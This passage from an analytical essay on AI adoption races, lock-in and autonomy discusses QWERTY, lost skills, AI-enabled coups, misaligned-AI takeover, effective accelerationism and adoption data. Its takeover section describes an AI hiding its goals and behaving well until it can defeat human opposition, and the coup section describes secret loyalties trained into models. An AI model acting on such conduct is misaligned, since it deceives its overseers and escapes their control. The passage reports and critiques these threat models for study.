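David also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of Liebowitz and Margolis's case, disputes this evidence. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak got 75% faster, while 18 who practised on QWERTY got 28% faster. But the testers calculated the Dvorak group's gain from its first and last scores, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four scores and the average of its last four. Averaging the first four scores was enough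 to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

Puffert reports estimates of Dvorak's real advantage of 2% to about 10%, and he accepts that retraining would not be worthwhile. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing lessons tipped the market toward QWERTY. So QWERTY probably owes its position to history, but the loss from keeping it is small.

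The story poses another problem for the acceleration argument, which predicts that people will adapt to machines. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits, so the manufacturers adapted. In David's words, it paid "to adapt machines to the habits of men". Who adapts depends on which is easier to change, and software is much easier to change than a typewriter. An employer therefore has most reason to press a code reviewer to adapt where nobody can make the software suit her. Still, the habits of a few thousand early typists committed everyone who learned to type afterwards to the same keyboard.

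### Momentum and lost skills

The American historian Thomas Hughes studied large systems, such as electricity networks, which include companies, laws and training colleges as well as machines. People can decide fairly freely how to use such a system while it is young. As it grows, more people's jobs and skills depend on it, and it gains what Hughes called technological momentum. One of his examples was the German chemical industry, whose engineers had become expert in high-pressure chemistry. In the 1920s the company IG Farben invested heavily in using this expertise to turn coal into petrol. The petrol cost too much to compete with imports, and in 1933 the company signed an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for it.

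Hughes's theory implies that the dispute over technological determinism is partly about timing. A technology is more open to society's influence early on and constrains society more later. But people know least about a technology's effects at the start, when it is easiest to change.

People can also forget how to do without a system. Around 2000, the United States decided to refurbish a type of nuclear warhead that contained a secret material code-named Fogbank. The government had closed the plant that made it and kept few records of the process, and most of the staff who understood it had left. Making Fogbank again took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity that the original workers had not known was important.

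How long recovery takes depends heavily on how many experts are left. Suppose each expert can train two others every five years, who can then teach too. A profession with ten experts would have 270 after fifteen years, and a profession with one would have 27. If none were left, people would have to rediscover the skill.

Having teachers may not be enough either. David notes that businesses had little reason to pay for typing lessons, since a trained typist could take her skill to another employer. The wartime Navy did pay to retrain typists on Dvorak. If AI erodes the ability to review code unaided, a software company that wants the skill back will have the same problem. Professional bodies and unions might organise the training, but they need members, and some may have closed by then.

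### Rule that no longer decays

Many governments that were meant to last forever fell because other countries invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or their subjects rebelled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could make it possible to remove all of these causes. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

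A permanent institution needs its goals to survive without corruption. Computers can preserve them by storing several copies and correcting errors by majority vote. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular digit wrong in a year, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. The institution could also store an entire artificial mind, which could judge cases the founders never considered.

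The AI systems that run the institution must also keep pursuing those goals, even though the systems may change as they learn. In a difficult case, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask for its decision. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them vote. A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would stop philosophical inquiry.

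Lock-in requires that nobody can overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. The institution could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, watch for anyone making dangerous weapons, and stop potential rivals from leaving for space.

They conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are fairly sure it could store its goals and prevent revolts, but less sure it could keep AI systems loyal, because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably. They argue that this would be feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would do it.

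It is also unclear how much some of these changes would matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that rulers would not need a permanent system from the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

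Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage. Its chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, is about 35%, and keeps falling towards zero after that. If the 10% risk instead halves with each new stage, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. Longer and longer plans could keep a government in power for an extraordinarily long time, but permanent rule would also require the risk at each stage to keep falling.

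MacAskill thinks the events of this century will remove about a third of the present variation in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and the long-run claims are hard to test. Holden Karnofsky, who has also argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, lists that argument as a weakness of his own case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

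People living under a permanent regime might not object to it. MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced AI could design most of the population, artificial or biological, to approve of him, and so would not need to spy on them. Ord's scheme would then class the regime as a desired dystopia instead of an enforced one.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

A group must take power before it can make its rule permanent. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove the need for soldiers to cooperate in a coup.

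They describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would remain when armies and ministries adopted them. A few people might also get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

An adoption race could make such a coup easier. A government rushing to automate its army before its rivals do would have less time to check the systems for hidden loyalties. MacAskill also thinks that if AI began improving itself very quickly, even a small lead could soon become decisive. But a coup would still require people who wanted to seize power, whereas under the acceleration argument people could lose autonomy just by trying not to fall behind.

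### Takeover by misaligned AI

A sudden takeover requires AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The usual argument also assumes that power would help with almost any such goal, and that an AI system would understand this and behave well until it could win. A system or group of systems must then become able to defeat human opposition, perhaps by hacking, manipulating people or taking control of weapons. Each of these assumptions is disputed.

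A takeover could happen within weeks or even days, while adoption races usually take years. People might see few warning signs before a takeover, but they would have little doubt afterwards that it had happened. Dependence on AI can grow visibly without alarming anyone. An engineer who adopts AI to keep her job has agreed to use it, however reluctantly, whereas nobody would have agreed to a takeover.

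These differences affect what companies test for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the risks on which leading developers typically base their tests of AI capabilities, and the list includes sudden but not gradual loss of control. Such tests would do little to reveal that a company or government was slowly becoming unable to manage without AI.

MacAskill notes that an AI takeover would probably not end civilisation, because the AI systems would build their own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be worse than a permanent human dictatorship therefore has to judge which civilisation would be better, as well as whether one would survive.

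### Practices that people gave up

In September 1967, Swedish drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right in a single morning. They could not have switched one at a time, so parliament set a date for everyone. The switch shows that collective action can overcome lock-in, but it is a poor example of collective choice, because 83% of voters had wanted to stay on the left in a referendum twelve years earlier.

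Britain's coal wagons were harder to replace. Railways hauled coal in very small wagons well into the twentieth century, and Puffert cites an estimate that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons. The railways had to carry them or pay heavy compensation, and would save little until most of them were gone. The small wagons disappeared after the Second World War, when the state nationalised the mines and the railways.

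Child labour was tied more closely to competition. British mill owners warned that restrictions would help foreign rivals, but the Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce the ban. The economists Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van later showed how a ban could sustain itself. When many children work, adult wages can stay so low that families need their children's earnings. If children stop working, adult wages may rise enough that parents no longer want to send them to work. Child labour has declined slowly, from 246 million children in 2000 to 138 million in 2024, according to UN estimates.

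Leaded petrol stayed on sale for about a century. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly, despite early warnings that it was poisonous. Many American cars built from 1975 onwards had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Drivers lost very little by switching, but nobody could undo the harm to people who had absorbed lead as children.

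The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, directly addressed the incentive to stay out. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for alternatives. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could profit from selling the replacements.

In each case, some authority could bind nearly everyone whose choice mattered, and in most, people had an acceptable substitute. General-purpose AI would be harder to give up than leaded petrol because no other product does the same work at a similar cost. A ban on one use of AI, such as monitoring workers, would be closer to these examples.

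If the authority is not wide enough, a society that has abandoned a technology for generations may have to take it up again when a better-armed outsider appears. Japan almost completely stopped using guns while it was isolated, but as Finnveden and colleagues recount, its government rearmed after a US fleet arrived in 1853.

### When a race could become permanent

Increasing returns and lost skills can support the acceleration argument without the assumption that AI is misaligned. Both can result from an adoption race, and both help explain why adoption gets harder to reverse. But people have often overcome such difficulties eventually, so neither is enough to show that a race would lead to existential catastrophe.

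Permanent rule by a human group doesn't require misaligned AI either. Finnveden and colleagues' argument depends on AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers choose. An adoption race could give one group the power to build such a system, but wouldn't by itself make that group want to rule forever. A takeover by misaligned AI is a separate danger, although haste could make it more likely.

MacAskill describes a technology that would link the race much more closely to lock-in. He thinks people will probably be able to choose their own beliefs and desires much more precisely one day, and that they might face strong social pressure to make some of these choices irreversible. Suppose employers favoured workers who had altered themselves to enjoy very long hours and never want to change back. Each worker might accept the alteration to keep her job, and afterwards she would sincerely defend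 it. Lock-in could happen this way without a dictator, even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

In this case, a constraint would produce a permanent adaptive preference. This would require a control over the brain that nobody has, and laws could forbid employers from asking for the alteration. Children would still be born without it, so it would last beyond one generation only if they faced the same pressure as adults or their parents chose it for them.

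## The view that faster progress enlarges freedom

In 1870 a full-time worker in Germany worked about 3,284 hours a year, or 63 hours a week without a holiday. By 2017 the average German worker worked 1,354 hours a year. Advocates of faster progress see this as a gain in autonomy, because people can do as they like with the time they don't have to spend working. They think critics who point to the new pressures of acceleration take its freedoms for granted.

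### Longer lives and shorter hours

The figures on hours come from Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, which combines data from the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns with data for recent decades from the Penn World Table, an economic database. If people are awake for 16 hours a day, paid work took up 56% of a German worker's waking life in 1870 and 23% in 2017. American workers' hours fell from 3,096 to 1,757 a year over the same period.

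Global life expectancy at birth rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data. Much of the increase came from fewer deaths in childhood, and people who reached adulthood in 1900 typically lived past 32. The Maddison Project estimates that average income, measured as output per person, rose about fourteenfold worldwide between 1820 and 2018, after adjusting for prices.

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) points out that the twentieth century's worst disasters appear as dips on a chart of life expectancy. These include both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but better food, sanitation and medicine outweighed all of them.

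The figures on hours somewhat overstate the improvement, because the recent ones include part-time workers and the early ones do not. Hours in 1870 were also unusually long, because industrialisation had lengthened the working year. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth used witness testimony from criminal courts to reconstruct Londoners' days, and found that working hours rose substantially in the late eighteenth century. The average German now works about 400 fewer hours a year than the average American, with much the same technology. Growth made shorter hours possible, but unions, laws and customs helped determine how much of the gain people took as free time.

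Rosa could accept all these numbers, since his complaint is about how much people have to fit into the hours they have.

### More choice, and sooner

The case for growth can rest on choice rather than happiness. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith argues that people should have as much choice as possible, including choices that make them unhappy. He calls this a moral intuition that he can't prove. In one of his examples, people have chosen to have fewer children as technology has progressed, and he doesn't object if they want the world's population to shrink. The research Sparrow relied on, which finds little link between income and happiness, therefore doesn't count against Smith's argument.

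Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more combative case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He concedes that machines take some decisions away from people. In a passage quoted in Silicon Florist's *a16z releases “Techno-Optimist Manifesto”* (2023), he calls this "undoubtedly true, yet more than offset" by the freedom to create our own lives. His argument assumes that choices gained and lost can be added up. A code reviewer might get a longer weekend but lose her say over how she works, and she might have preferred to keep that say.

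Andreessen also argues that delay kills. He calls a pause in AI development that lets preventable deaths happen "a form of murder", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Murder requires an intention to kill, so a government's refusal to pay for a hospital would be a better comparison, though the deaths from a pause would still be real. Buterin complains that bioethicists too often treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

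A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether delay makes AI safer. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. To offset them, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, about 8 billion people, by 0.075 percentage points. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put this chance at 5–10% on average, so the delay would have to remove only about a hundredth of the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that a pause would do nothing to reduce it, will conclude from the same arithmetic that delay leads to more deaths than it prevents.

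The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests could weigh heavily on either side. It also leaves out lost options. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) hope that automation will bring longer lives, an end to chronic pain, better cognition and precise control over one's own emotions. Several of these changes worry Thomas and Sotala. But being able to change her body would greatly increase the autonomy of someone in constant pain, and she might not live long enough to benefit if it came decades late.

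### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen is associated with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. 404 Media notes that he put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. But his manifesto appeals to human abundance, while the movement's founders began their argument with physics.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life. They take it to mean that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more energy, which living things do well and intelligent ones do better. Jezos and bayeslord treat companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to those most useful to civilisation. They argue that regulators can't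 steer such a complicated system because nobody can observe or model enough of it, and that people should instead follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations.

Jezos and bayeslord's argument for markets draws on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness. For example, if one group of companies doesn't grow and an equally large group grows by 10% a year, the average growth rate is 5%. A year later the second group is bigger, so the average has risen to 5.24%, although no company has changed its behaviour. If every company had grown by 5%, the average would have stayed at 5%.

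This is a good reason to let companies try different things. But fitness in the example means only growth, and the average would rise in the same way if the faster companies grew by wearing out their staff.

An essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes the physics seriously but rejects the moral conclusion. Even if the universe favours some arrangement of matter, it doesn't follow that people should want it. A reader who commented on the original notes made the same point with a parable in which a doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer and explains at length how the nutrients in her body will help younger living things to grow.

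Strict e/acc is a poor defence of human autonomy. Jezos and bayeslord value freedom to experiment because it keeps the larger system adaptable, and they claim "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They also dismiss Bostrom's fear that unconscious machines might outcompete conscious beings, arguing that consciousness would be an evolutionary advantage. In Bostrom's scenario it is a disadvantage, and neither side has evidence about minds that don't exist yet.

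Most people who use the label seem to mean something milder. They are mostly expressing optimism that AI will be a tool for humanity, as the Foundation for American Innovation's essay notes. Its writer, who describes a philosophical affinity with the movement, nevertheless warns that AI could pull civilisation towards a "post-human equilibrium that no one individual intended", as farming did to hunter-gatherers. This closely resembles Assadi's evolutionary future.

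### Defensive acceleration

Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, shares much of the enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Technology produced London's smog of 1952 and later helped clear the air, but only because people decided to clear it. He doubts that the pursuit of profit alone would have done this.

He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes people. He expects competition to favour civilisations that let machines take charge, which might leave people living comfortably as pets. He also shares the fear that surveillance could make a small elite's rule permanent.

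His answer is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting a central authority over them. He compares them to Switzerland's mountains, which made the country hard to invade and so helped its decentralised politics to survive. Here are some of his examples:

- Cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that people can make locally and give themselves could make compulsory public-health measures unnecessary.
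- A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a person prove one fact without revealing others. She could show that she is a citizen entitled to vote, for instance, without showing which citizen she is.
- Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, displays notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, so no official has to decide what is true.

The vaccine example shows most clearly how a technology could enlarge autonomy. A government that can stop an epidemic with a vaccine has less reason to tell people what to do.

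In the adoption game, technology of this kind would protect a player who holds out when her rival adopts. Without it, the holdout keeps 33.3 of the prize of 100. If it let her keep 45, the adopter would get 55, or 45 after subtracting the adoption cost of 10. That is less than the 50 the adopter would have had if neither had adopted, so the race would never start. This is a small-scale version of what Assadi calls strong defensive advantage.

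But Buterin's examples mostly protect people against attack or domination, and a worker who loses a promotion to a faster colleague has not been attacked. She would need legal protections, such as unemployment insurance or a limit on working hours.

Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. He also admits that decentralised groups deal badly with harm. He once proposed letting donors to a shared fund for Ethereum projects pay to reduce the funding of projects they thought were harmful, and many people hated the idea. People may therefore still need a central authority for some problems that defensive technology can't solve.

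### Barnett and the peaceful transfer of influence

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He has defended two claims that are easy to confuse. In their joint essay, Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that full automation is both inevitable and desirable, but they don't say that AI systems should have rights or hold power. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, which he wrote alone, Barnett (2025) argues that it could be morally acceptable for people to lose most of their relative influence to AI.

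The essay on automation is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is freedom. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They warn that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. They thus use the second premise of the acceleration argument, that people who abstain lose ground, as a reason to go faster. If they are right, individuals may end up with many more options through a process that societies never had a choice about.

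Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can favour some technologies over others. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, objects that Barnett and colleagues' essay spends a paragraph and a half arguing that automation is good and offers no evidence. The essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply to the company, does list benefits that would be very valuable, but it doesn't explain how people without jobs would get a share of them.

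Barnett's essay depends on a distinction between violent and "peaceful human disempowerment". In the peaceful kind, people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, but nobody attacks them, takes their property or leaves them destitute. His historical model is the landed aristocracy, which lost influence through industrialisation. Many aristocrats still prospered by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

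Barnett also makes a moral argument. Parents let a child grow up, become independent and perhaps gain power, and he sees no good reason to refuse this to an AI system with the same mental capacities just because it runs on silicon. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people who exist only to serve their parents, and whose makers rewrite their minds if they begin to want anything else. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks many plans for aligning AI resemble it. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is how far beings get what they want, so he doesn't think an AI system must feel pleasure and pain to count.

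He accepts that AI is much less predictable than children, and that its freedoms should therefore expand gradually. In 2023 he described a slow loss of human control as a way things could go very badly. He has since said that he should have distinguished voluntary transfers of control from violent ones, and that he expects voluntary ones to be good or at least neutral.

The comparison with the aristocrats is reassuring for people who own a lot. But the aristocrats lived on rents, whereas most people today live on wages, and the spread of machines hurt hand-loom weavers much more than it hurt aristocrats. Barnett expects everyone else to live on welfare payments, investments, help from relatives, and some jobs in which customers prefer a human. One critic asked what would happen if AI systems lawfully bought up farmland until people couldn't feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would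 be bad, but he thinks such a rich economy could easily provide for everyone. Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether it would.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar policy out of concern for human safety. In the *Virginia Law Review*, they propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. Small trades repeated over many years would then give both sides a reason to stay at peace. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to an AI system and a successful attack would bring in 8 once. The attack is then worth more than a few years of trade but less than nine. If people had so little to offer that trade was worth only 0.1 a year, it would take more than 80 years of peace to exceed the value of an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such rights are no panacea and that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

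A lawful transfer can also happen without anyone agreeing to it as a whole. Each owner who sells a business to an AI system consents to that sale, but employees with nothing to sell and children born afterwards do not consent to any of it.

### Can later approval make a change free?

Both Smith and Barnett rely on people choosing. This becomes harder to judge when a change alters the people who make the choice.

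A hypothetical claims handler works at an insurance company that dismisses its slowest staff every spring. Colleagues who take a prescription stimulant settle a third more claims than she does. She starts taking the drug because she can't afford to lose the job. Two years later she says she is glad she did. She enjoys being absorbed in her work, and she no longer misses painting in the evenings.

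Some philosophers think that endorsing a desire on reflection is enough to make acting on it free. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. An addict may therefore act of his own free will if he is happy with his craving, but not if he hates it. On this view the claims handler is now acting freely, because she approves of the desire that leads her to take the drug. Frankfurt didn't think it mattered how a person had come to have such a desire.

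This has the advantage of taking her at her word. Nobody chooses the upbringing that forms their first tastes, so disqualifying every desire with an unchosen origin would leave few. But the drug may be affecting her judgement of it, so one would want to ask her again after a few weeks without it. On this view, Hanson's contented ems and Ord's desired dystopia would also be acceptable, provided that the inhabitants approve on reflection.

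John Christman, another American philosopher, holds that the history of a desire matters to whether it is autonomous. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he asks whether a person would have resisted the way her desire developed if she had paid attention to it. The claims handler passes this test if she tried the drug, found that she liked concentrating for hours, and reconsidered what she wanted from her work. She fails it if her employer hid evidence that the drug dulls people's interest in everything else, and she would have objected had she known.

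In an awkward in-between case, nobody deceived her, and she knew from the start that she was taking the drug under pressure. She may resent the pressure and still regard her new enjoyment as her own. What she wants now might then pass Christman's test, even though she had hardly any choice when she began.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined how missing options affect what people want. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's new opinion is an adaptive preference, which he forms without noticing. This differs from learning, in which a person tries several things and finds out which she likes, and from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, as a person might when she decides to make the best of a small town.

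Elster would want to know why the claims handler stopped missing her painting. She may have found work more satisfying, or she may have stopped wanting free evenings because she couldn't have them. He suggests that the difference shows when the missing option returns, because adaptive preferences tend to reverse while lessons from experience usually last. Someone could offer her a job with the same pay and no need for the drug. If she took it at once and started painting again, her approval was probably adaptive. If she turned it down, she had probably come to like the life she had, although she might also have become dependent on the drug or be reluctant to change jobs.

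Elster's account also supports the optimists. A villager in 1700 who never wished to travel or read may have been content, like the fox, because those things were out of reach. If so, growth gave people's wants room to expand rather than corrupting a free preference for the simple life. Some of the discontent that critics blame on modern life may come from people wanting more because they can now get it.

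### What refusing costs

All three accounts concern the claims handler's present wants. Her later approval can't show whether she could have said no on the first day. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz counted acceptable alternatives as part of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), so on his view a person who likes her only tolerable option still isn't autonomous.

Critics reply that the long-run figures are averages, and an average can rise while a particular option disappears. Suppose a town has 20 kinds of job, and growth raises this to 40 and doubles everyone's pay. If all 40 require the drug and none of the original 20 did, people have twice as many jobs to choose from, but nobody can refuse the drug and keep working. People in this town could still work shorter hours and live longer. To find out whether people could refuse, researchers would have to look at what happened to those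 who did.

Optimists answer that in every society people suffer for refusing some things. A farm labourer in 1800 could hardly refuse to work the harvest, and in many villages he could not safely refuse the local religion either. Today a person who won't learn to read has very few jobs open to her, but few people call literacy a loss of autonomy. Every society will fall short if critics compare it with one where nobody suffers for refusing. Growth has also made many refusals easier. Someone with savings can leave a bad employer, and unemployment benefits can help someone without savings do the same.

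This is a fair answer, but literacy is an easy case. It helps people in almost every kind of life, including those who later turn against the society that taught them, while a drug that helps its user process claims may leave her less able to do anything else. A high cost of refusing can also mean two different things. Suppose everyone earned 50 before the drug arrived. If people who take it now earn 100 and people who refuse still earn 50, the refusers give up half of what they could earn but lose nothing they had. If their pay instead falls to 30 because employers prefer faster workers, they have to take the drug just to keep what they had. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly distinguished offers from threats by whether a proposal leaves a person better or worse off than she would otherwise have been.

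Pay alone may not show which case applies. People who take the drug can spend some of their extra income on housing and push up rents. Someone who refuses it and still earns 50 could then be unable to afford her old flat, even though her employer never threatened her or cut her wages.

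## Does competition leave people and companies a choice?

The first two premises of the acceleration argument are that companies that adopt AI gain an advantage and companies that abstain lose ground. If so, businesses without AI should be in some trouble by now. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, so about four in five did not.

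### The firms that abstain

The Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new question covers a marketing department that drafts emails with a chatbot, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption. But even on the old question, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

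Counting firms also makes AI look rarer than it is. According to a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The average user was therefore about twice the size of the average non-user. Many of the firms that don't use AI are presumably small businesses, such as roofers and hairdressers, whose rivals don't use it either, so they aren't yet under competitive pressure to adopt it.

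Firms' forecasts of their AI use give a hint of how much pressure they are under to adopt it. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared how many firms expected to use AI with how many did so six months later. In 2023 the share of users grew by 14%, about half as much as firms had predicted. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% did. If rivals were forcing firms to adopt AI in a hurry, many more firms would probably end up using it than had planned to. But firms can also see the pressure coming and plan for it, so the comparison may not reveal it.

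### Are abstainers losing?

The best evidence on whether AI users pull ahead comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated how each generation of AI tools changed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

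Demirer and colleagues think human bottlenecks prevent most of the gain from AI. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean neither could replace the other at all. If AI and people count equally in production, a standard economic model with this elasticity implies that raising AI's contribution by 180%, with human work unchanged, increases output by only about 24%. Even unlimited AI would increase it by no more than 26%.

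Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. In the adoption game, this would mean that the prize had not grown, so a developer who used AI to release more apps would mostly be taking users from other developers. This is good evidence that the gain is positional, but usage is a rough measure of the prize, because a better app can be worth more to people who spend no more time on it.

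People who didn't use earlier AI tools gave up very little. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier to spot AI-generated functions in 30 million commits. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* adds that less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. A beginner who didn't use AI at the end of 2024 would therefore have lost little or no output.

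A worker who doesn't use AI would be further behind today, but how far depends on what her manager counts. A colleague with an autonomous agent produces nearly three times as many commits as she does, but less than a third more releases. If her manager counts commits, she can come under heavy pressure even though little of her colleague's lead reaches customers.

Outside software, the evidence is mostly from surveys. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents think AI has improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had any effect on their organisation's earnings, the same share as a year before, according to ITPro. Few companies had got far with agents, the systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling them up in IT, 10% in software engineering and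 3% in manufacturing. The survey's 1,719 responses, from 97 countries, were all self-assessments, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

Earnings can stay flat at firms that adopt AI even if firms without it would lose money. If every firm in an industry adopts AI and cuts its prices, customers get the benefit and nobody's profits rise, but a firm without AI would lose money if it had to match those prices. Earnings would also stay flat if AI weren't very useful yet. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the accounts of similar firms that did not adopt AI.

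### What the order to double output did

A study by He and colleagues separated the effect of AI tools from the effect of the order at the software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If everyone's output rose 10% one month because of the new target, for example, only a developer's increase beyond 10% would count as an effect of AI.

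He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI. In their main estimate, it raised each user's output by 46%. Two other methods, which avoid using earlier adopters as a comparison group, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain was not statistically significant. Apart from the effect of adoption, output rose about 10% across the company after the order.

Still, the order set off the wave of adoption in which most developers started using Claude Code, the company's main AI tool. They may have been curious or worried about missing the target, but the logs record only when they started, not why.

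The same target was also much harder for some engineers to reach. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories less than about four years old, but by only 12% in older ones. He and colleagues could not rule out that it had no effect in the older repositories. An engineer who maintained old code had to meet the standard set by colleagues whose work suited the tools. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained the most, at 86%.

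Although each reviewer came to handle twice as much work, the company dealt with its human bottleneck mostly by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the acceleration argument, which says that pressure falls on the slow person to change, because the company could rely less on reviewers instead.

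### Can a worker refuse?

The 113 developers who never used AI worked under the same target as everyone else. The study by He and colleagues measured output rather than pay, promotion or dismissal, so it can't show how refusing AI affected their careers.

Some companies require employees to use AI rather than just giving them an incentive to. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had then dismissed those who had no good reason for not doing so. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, as He and colleagues note.

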